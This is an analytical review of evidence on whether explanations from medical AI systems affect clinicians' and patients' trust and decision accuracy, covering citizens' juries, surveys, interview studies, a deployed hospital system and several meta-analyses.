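Conversation may be the most important difference between a colleague and an AI. A doctor can ask a colleague how sure he is, what else he considered, and whether a fever would change his mind. Gaube and colleagues noted in 2021 that automated advice usually doesn't allow this kind of exchange and often gives no sign of uncertainty. They also pointed out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first and lead them to search for evidence that confirms it. A doctor might therefore think more critically about a colleague's advice, even if the colleague's explanation were no better than the AI's.

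Language models can answer follow-up questions, which removes part of this difference. But their answers may be post hoc too, and Hill warns that an AI's ability to produce plausible reasons could hide the parts of its process that would alarm people. A colleague can also rationalise, but can look at the image again and may notice something they missed. A language model that can examine images might do the same, or might only produce a better defence of its first answer.

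Very few studies compare a colleague's full spoken reasons with an AI's explanation. The X-ray experiments used written findings and arrows from a stranger, and the sepsis experiment used a plot of doses. A better test would give physicians the same right and wrong diagnoses from a real colleague and from an AI, with and without reasons, and let some of them ask questions. The wrong diagnoses would matter most, because a colleague who can answer every question may be better at persuading a physician to accept a wrong one.

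## Surveys, interviews and systems in use

Patients and clinicians generally say they want medical AI to give explanations. But when two UK citizens' juries had to choose, most members preferred an accurate system that explained almost nothing to a less accurate one that gave explanations. In interviews, clinicians also give reasons for trusting a system that have little to do with explanations: its outputs match their own judgment, it has worked in a hospital like theirs, or respected colleagues support it.

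Surveys record what people say they would choose in an imagined situation, but people may act differently on a busy hospital ward. Interviews can reveal reasons for trust or distrust that no experimenter thought to test, but they cannot measure how much each reason matters. Studies of working systems are more realistic, but a hospital usually gets the predictions, the explanations and a new screen layout all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed users' trust.

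### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear expert evidence for several days and then vote on a question of policy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 jurors and lasting five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI and chose between three systems for each:

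- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was as accurate as a human expert and came with a partial explanation, which showed the variables that mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C was more accurate than a human expert and came with almost no explanation.

| Use of AI | Jurors choosing A | Jurors choosing B | Jurors choosing C | Jurors calling an explanation very or fairly important |
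|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and fewer rejected kidneys. One juror said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In hiring, accuracy mattered less to jurors because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They also thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

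The witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other fields. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a support worker from a stroke charity and a kidney patient waiting for a donor. In the other two cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from job applicants or defendants.

The organisers also built the trade-off into the options, choosing accuracy levels that made them clearly different rather than levels that matched real systems. The votes are no reason to prefer a black box where a readable model is just as accurate, which Rudin argues is often the case.

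Jurors mostly considered whether the person affected by a decision should get an explanation. Physicians have other reasons to want one, since they may have to answer for the decision and explain it to the patient. This may be part of why 88% of the physicians in Diprose's survey preferred explained AI, though they did not have to give up any accuracy to get it. One juror feared that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation. In the experiments, however, explanations increased this kind of over-reliance more often than they reduced it.

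### Surveys that weigh several features

Researchers can also estimate how much people value each feature of a system by asking them to choose between imaginary systems that differ in several features. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of this kind by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, who gave explainability 29.5% and accuracy 16.0%. In the same survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

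Weights like these depend on the options people see, which may explain why they seem to contradict the juries. If every system is between 90% and 92% accurate, even people who care a great deal about accuracy will give it a low weight. The juries chose between systems that ranged from worse than an expert to better than one, and had days to think about what the difference would mean for patients.

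In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 descriptions of clinical AI that varied in eight features. Explainability had a large effect on trust (0.63), but so did a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among the clinical team (0.64). The system's stated accuracy had a small effect (0.10). Ríos-Díaz classes five of the features, including explainability, familiarity and team agreement, as "process" signals, and the other three, including accuracy, as "outcome" signals. Ríos-Díaz calculates that process signals made up 80.3% of the total effect, but they would have made up 62.5% even if every feature had mattered equally, because they are five of the eight features.

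The small effect of accuracy is surprising, because the general practitioners in Chu and colleagues' experiment trusted an unreliable AI far less than a reliable one. Those doctors saw the wrong suggestions, whereas the Spanish clinicians only read a description. People may respond more to mistakes they see than to a reported accuracy figure. If so, publishing a system's accuracy would do little to help clinicians calibrate their trust before they use it.

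*Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from November 2026 in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed. Human oversight was the main reason they were open to it.

People who value explanations do not necessarily use them to catch errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, including 64% who agreed strongly. Yet when shown false diagnoses with explanations, half of the physicians trusted the diagnoses. The explanations may not have caused this, since some physicians might have trusted the same diagnoses without them.

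People's willingness to adopt a system with explanations can also differ from how useful they find the explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten participants considered AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Most said they would rather adopt it with explanations than as a black box. This preference was strongest for feature attribution, with a median of 5.0 against 4.5 for explanations based on high-level concepts. Yet they rated feature attribution as less useful than the concept-based explanations (3.5 against 4.0).

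### When clinicians want reasons

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up that displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus, with a feature attribution explaining the prediction. One participant said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk when they would have said moderate or low, but doubted they would if the AI matched their own impression.

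Wu and colleagues draw a general conclusion from this, although they quote only one person on the point. Their conclusion does fit the experiment in which people spent much less time on an AI's explanation when the AI had confirmed their first choice.

Looking at a program's reasons only after a disagreement saves time, but it leaves shared mistakes unexamined. In the worked example based on the melanoma study, the clinician and the program were both wrong about six of the 100 lesions, and a clinician using this approach would never see the program's reasons for those six.

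Some of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, of which the system attributed 15 points to homelessness, and said that social workers might then try to find the patient housing. Finding housing for a homeless patient is sensible, but the explanation would not show that doing so would lower the risk by 15 points. Homelessness might add a lot to the predicted risk because it tends to occur alongside other problems that housing would not solve.

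Other participants cared more about ordinary details on the screen than about the model's weights. The mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, so one participant could not tell how old the information on drug use was. A clinician needs the date to judge whether the prediction still applies, even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

Participants rated their trust in the mock-up at 3.96 out of 5 on average. The patients were imaginary and the researchers had set the risk levels by hand, so the system had no real track record to compare these ratings with.

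Developers may misjudge what clinicians want to know. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their existing routine.

### Which explanations people prefer

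In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), Haas, Högemann and Thomas showed 15 German professionals who treat heart patients three explanations of one prediction about a sudden worsening of heart failure. The first was a SHAP chart, with a bar for each blood measurement's contribution. The second was a table of counterfactuals, and the third was a written rule giving conditions under which the model would make this prediction. Twelve participants ranked the chart first, and ten ranked the rule last.

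The ranking for trust was less clear. Twelve participants said something positive about how the counterfactuals affected their trust, compared with eleven for the chart and seven for the rule. The formats also differed, as they did in the cancer-risk study by Rago and colleagues, so participants may have liked the chart's bars and colours as much as its content.

Ten participants said the chart agreed with their clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said of its most important factor, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". This fits the finding that clinicians trust an AI somewhat more when its reasons overlap with theirs.

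Several participants also misunderstood what they saw. Some did not know what a SHAP value was, and some read the separate counterfactuals as a series of steps. A short explanation from the interviewer cleared up the confusion about the chart, but a cardiologist using the system at work would not have that help.

Patients may like counterfactuals more than doctors do. In a study reported in *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This may be because a counterfactual describes what would have to change for the result to be better, which sounds like advice.

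Six participants in the heart-failure study also connected counterfactuals with choosing a treatment. Haas and colleagues caution against this interpretation. The model might predict a lower risk for a patient with a lower potassium level, but this does not mean that lowering this patient's potassium would help.

### Two explanations of one alert

Post hoc explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would think of such differences. The researchers used a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, and showed the three main factors behind an alert according to each of two methods.

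For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Participants were largely untroubled by the differences as long as the alert was accurate. They treated the alert as a reason to examine the patient and expected to find the cause themselves.

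This attitude makes sense for an alert that only sends a nurse to a bedside, because a wrong reason would do little harm. It would be riskier if the explanation guided treatment. Similarly, one senior doctor said that he or she would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

Rahman and colleagues showed only alerts that had turned out to be correct. Explanations should matter most on a ward, where a clinician has to judge a strange explanation before knowing whether the alert is correct. An implausible reason might be the only sign that the alert is false, or it might come from a poor explanation of a sound prediction. The two methods can help clinicians distinguish these cases only if they disagree more often when the model is wrong, which these interviews could not test.

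### Experience, colleagues and local evidence

Eleven of the 14 Australian clinicians mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared when discussing what would make them trust an alert system. Nine mentioned evidence that the system worked. One doctor said that proof from a similar hospital with similar electronic systems would win their trust more quickly. Two mentioned the influence of opinion leaders, and a senior doctor wanted colleagues with expertise in deteriorating patients to endorse the algorithm. These counts don't measure how strongly each factor affected the clinicians.

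Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help to establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each clinician only once, and none of the clinicians reported having used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. A study that followed the same clinicians over months could test whether they stop opening the explanations and, if so, whether they stop because they have come to trust the tool or because they are busy.

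One of the HIV clinicians, who described themselves as inherently distrustful of AI, wanted to use a system alongside their normal practice before relying on it. This would let clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the system's, then compare both with what happened to the patient.

Clinicians learn less reliably from experience with a system when they cannot tell whether it was right. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or the nurse's response may have prevented the problem. Clinicians may then judge the system by whether it agrees with them.

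In a Danish study, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic while the five tried an AI on four invented patients. The AI estimated which of four treatments suited each patient, showed how uncertain the estimate was, and listed the patient's answers that counted for and against it. One psychologist trusted the AI more after using it because its estimates matched their own judgment, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

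The doubt was justified, because the researchers had trained the AI on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists. Its agreement with them showed that it had learned to imitate their choices, but the training data probably also included any mistakes they commonly made.

Besides reassuring the psychologists, the explanations directed some of them to evidence they had missed. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire, which left several psychologists unsure what to recommend. The AI suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer in which the patient had reported having a phobia. The psychologists could check this answer in the patient's record at once, so they had a good reason to accept the suggestion even if the explanation did not accurately describe the AI's computation.

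Even so, the psychologists would rely on the AI only for limited purposes. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but one objected to letting it reject anyone, and another wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account. Several were uneasy that it ignored what patients had written in their own words. Kelly and colleagues had not told them how accurate the AI was, and some said they would need such evidence before using it. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the explanations supported intrinsic trust, but the psychologists also wanted test results as a basis for extrinsic trust.

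Clinicians often leave this kind of checking to others. According to Mingels and Penders, clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands largely delegated trust and accountability to institutions but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A doctor may be justified in trusting a tool because the hospital approved it, provided someone there tested it on local patients.

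### A system in hospital use

Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used. AICare, a system that hospitals in China have built into their daily work, does provide explanations. It predicts the risk of death within a year for patients with end-stage kidney disease and the risk of premature birth during pregnancy. Clinicians see a curve of the patient's risk over time, a ranked list of risk factors and a summary written by a language model.

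In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians. Although the system was already in use, the test took place in a quiet office with anonymised records. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five from the records alone.

With AICare, clinicians' confidence in their assessments rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the eight clinicians for whom the researchers could measure it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dermatologists in the melanoma experiment showed the same pattern.

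Nine clinicians also gave interviews, describing explanations that had raised their trust and others that had destroyed it. One usually watched albumin and potassium, and said that the AI's emphasis on sodium and a hormone "opened up my thinking". Another lost trust when the summary flagged a digestive disease that the patient's data recorded as absent. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it", she said. A third clinician distrusted the system because the priority it gave to cystatin C, a blood marker, contradicted conventional knowledge.

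These losses of trust were not equally justified. The digestive disease was plainly an error, but the error was in the written summary, and the risk prediction may still have been sound. The emphasis on cystatin C might have been a flaw or a real pattern that doctors had not noticed, and the clinician's surprise was not enough to tell which.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that transparency amplifies both trust and distrust. Their interviews suggest how this could happen, but their experiment did not test it, because it compared AICare with no AI rather than with the same predictions shown without explanations. The clinicians might have trusted or distrusted an unexplained risk score just as strongly.

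The scoring could also have hidden such an effect, because the researchers averaged trust and distrust items into a single figure (5.18 out of 7), the practice Scharowski and colleagues criticised. A better test would hide the explanations from some clinicians and report trust and distrust separately.

Unlike most interview studies, this one also recorded what clinicians did on the screen. Nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for three junior ones. The senior clinicians also switched more often between the patient's history and current condition. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that senior clinicians used the explanations to challenge the AI, while junior ones used them to organise their own analysis.

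The accuracy figures are consistent with this, though they come from only five senior and three junior clinicians. With AICare, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the senior clinicians and fell from 73.3% to 60% among the junior ones. If larger studies confirmed this pattern, it would mean that explanations are least likely to be checked by the people who most need their help.

Clinicians who check an AI's reasons may accept only part of its advice. Haas and colleagues describe a study of sepsis treatment recommendations in which clinicians found the AI more useful with explanations, but weighed its suggestions against their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. A hospital that only counted accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this partial reliance.

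## What reviews and meta-analyses find

Reviews mostly find that explanations are associated with higher trust. But the average association is weak and varies widely between studies, and much of the evidence comes from small studies or studies with no condition in which people saw only the AI's output. Pooled results also show that explanations add little to the accuracy people achieve with the AI's output alone.

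### A pooled correlation

A 2025 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 90 studies, found an average correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability and trust therefore share about 4% of their variation (the correlation squared). The rest of the variation in trust is related to other factors, such as the system's accuracy or how people felt about AI beforehand.

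If the correlation came from experiments with two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a standardised difference of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 = 0.40

With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61% of the time. If explanations made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

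The narrow interval around 0.196 applies only to the average correlation. The meta-analysis also reports an I² of 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. It estimates the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. The true correlation in a new study could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01, which is almost no relationship between explainability and trust, to about 0.37.

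The paper calls the correlation "moderate" in its abstract but weak in its results section. "Weak" better fits the usual convention, in which 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Some figures in its tables differ from those in the text. It also says it excluded qualitative studies, yet it counts 30 that used qualitative methods, and it is hard to see how a study based only on interviews could supply a correlation. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat the exact figure with caution, but they don't show that the true correlation is zero.

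A more serious problem is that a correlation between explainability and trust does not measure the effect of adding an explanation. Survey respondents who already like a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. Developers who explain their systems may also build better ones. The value of 0.40 is only a conversion, and adding explanations to an existing system might raise trust by much less.

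A better estimate would come from a meta-analysis of experiments that randomly assigned people to see the output with or without an explanation. There seems to be none for trust, although there may be enough experiments for one. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a qualitative review of 107 experimental studies of how users respond to explanations, and it does not pool their effects. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heat maps accompanied complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down, gave them more to process or did not improve trust.

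### Reviews of clinicians

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched for studies published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust and three found no significant effect. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were.

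The five positive studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In one, physicians in Taiwan (295 took part) who perceived AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it, but this correlation could arise even if explanations had no effect. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people are often poor at judging what changed their minds. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

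Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. They sorted the results by direction, counting only studies that had measured an outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
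| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians mostly viewed explanations favourably, but results from the six studies that explicitly tested safety were evenly split. Both positive safety results came from designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One showed arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of highlighting parts of the image. Far more studies tested whether explanations increased trust than whether they led clinicians to accept the AI's mistakes.

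A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It covered 140 studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured in 53 of the 140 studies. They improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy in 38 of the 53, but in 22 some formats caused problems such as extra mental effort or over-reliance. Since 38 and 22 add up to 60, at least seven studies reported both benefits and problems.

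### Why counting positive studies is weak evidence

The 24 positive results out of 33 do not show that explanations increase clinicians' trust about 73% of the time, because a count gives every study equal weight. In the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a study of two physicians counts as much as the survey of 295. The study of two is among those that found no effect, although it was too small to have had much chance of detecting one.

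A count also ignores the size of each effect. A rise of 0.1 points and a rise of two points both count as positive, so 24 positive results could average out to a large increase or a trivial one.

Counts of positive results are particularly unreliable when studies are small, and the median study in the imaging review involved ten clinicians. If an explanation increased trust by an average of 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, an experiment in which ten clinicians rate the system with and without explanations would detect the increase only about one time in five. If all 33 studies were this size and counted as positive only when their results were statistically significant, we would expect about seven positive results. The review counted 24. The effects may have been larger than assumed here, but it may also be that some studies counted as positive without a significance test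 or that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

Many of the studies also lacked a suitable comparison. Ud Din and colleagues classify 20 of the studies they reviewed as descriptive, meaning that clinicians rated explanations with no comparison condition. These studies cannot show whether the explanations raised trust.

A review can count a study as positive even when the study compared AI predictions with and without explanations and found no clear effect of the explanations. The imaging review lists a study of 35 neurosurgeons among its positive results for diagnostic decisions because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But the AI's prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7%, and the further 0.8 points from the explanation were not statistically significant.

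The choice of outcome can also change how many studies a review counts as finding an effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues as having no effect, although arrows on the images raised a rating that combined trust with agreement and usefulness. A reviewer could reasonably classify that result either way.

Finally, reviews may include people or comparisons that do not match their question. The imaging review describes *GANterfactual* as its most rigorous study. *GANterfactual* compared three kinds of explanation but had no group that saw only the AI's output, so it could show that the kind of explanation affected trust, but not whether any kind raised it. The review also appears to count the study's 118 participants among its 861 clinicians, although they were not medical experts.

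### What explanations add to accuracy

A pooled estimate exists for users' accuracy, based on a kind of comparison that is missing for trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks, in which each decision is either right or wrong. It included only experiments that gave different people different kinds of help, since people who take part in several conditions may improve through practice.

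People given the AI's output and an explanation did much better than people working alone (standardised difference 0.52, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). But most of this benefit seems to come from the output rather than the explanation. Among 7,706 people who had the AI's output, adding an explanation improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without them about 53% of the time.

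The kind of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations based on examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Some comparison groups saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, which may have left explanations less to add, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

A small average effect on accuracy could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that explanations made them accept more right outputs and more wrong ones, as happened with the beer reviews. Haag's analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured neither trust nor how people's accuracy differed between right and wrong outputs. The small gain might come only from people more often following an AI that was more accurate than they were.

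### Weaker studies, larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common concerns were missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups, participants being removed after assignment, and the lack of a published analysis plan. A missing plan alone did not put a study in a worse category, since researchers in many of these fields rarely publish one.

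| Risk of bias | Studies in the meta-analysis | Gain in accuracy from adding an explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The gain among low-risk studies was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and its interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four studies were high-risk, so the pattern might be partly due to other features of those studies. But it is what we would expect if careless methods exaggerated the benefits.

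Nobody has shown the same pattern for trust, but there are reasons to suspect it. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten of their studies. In the imaging review, about 60% of studies had a high risk of bias and only eight had a low risk. That review automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, so its ratings partly reflect sample size, and a well-designed small study may be imprecise rather than biased. In one of the eight low-risk studies, giving 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation had no significant effect on their trust and made their diagnoses less accurate.

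Trust ratings are also easier to influence than accuracy scores. A clinician who guesses that the researchers hope explanations will help can raise their trust rating more easily than they can improve their diagnoses. This bias is especially likely in studies where participants see the system both with and without explanations and know what the researchers are testing.

### Combining people and AI

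*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. If explanations helped people to follow an AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, the two together might do better than either alone.

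This comparison is much stricter than Haag's, because an explanation could improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. The comparison does suggest, however, that people often rely too little on the AI when it is more accurate than they are. In such cases, an explanation that made them follow the AI more often would help, even if it slightly increased over-reliance.

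Explanations did not solve the problem in these experiments, but how well they worked may have depended on feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data, from 74 papers. The typical study had one session with 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

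Feedback could help because it lets people learn how often convincing explanations accompany wrong answers. The doctor in the worked example could learn this rate by comparing explanations with biopsy results. Without feedback, she would have to judge explanations by how plausible they seemed.

The evidence for this is only correlational, because none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Only 24 effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone. Feedback is also not always enough. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every decision, yet explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

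Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but still did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

That last result, which seems more favourable to explanations than Haag's, comes from comparing studies that had explanations with studies that did not, rather than groups within the same experiment. The studies with explanations may have used better AI systems or different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Their analysis also excluded papers that measured only people's opinions of a system, so it has little bearing on trust ratings.

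### Results that never appeared

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies without them. It particularly affects small studies, because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. If researchers publish only significant results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones.

Researchers look for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the plot should look like an upside-down funnel, with the imprecise studies scattered evenly on both sides of the average. If many small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one side of the funnel will be thin. Egger's test is a statistical check for this asymmetry.

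Haag found no sign of publication bias in the comparison between explained and unexplained AI (p = 0.52). This is mildly reassuring, but such a test can miss bias, and it would not show whether researchers measured several outcomes and reported only the best one. In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, the funnel plot for gains over people alone was lopsided, so small studies may have exaggerated those gains.

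The reviews of clinicians did not pool the effects, so they could not include such a test. Ud Din and colleagues judged that the studies differed too much in their images, tasks, explanations and measures for a meta-analysis. Researchers could make one possible by agreeing on a common trust scale, registering their experiments in advance and always including a group that sees only the output. They would also need to report trust separately for right and wrong outputs.
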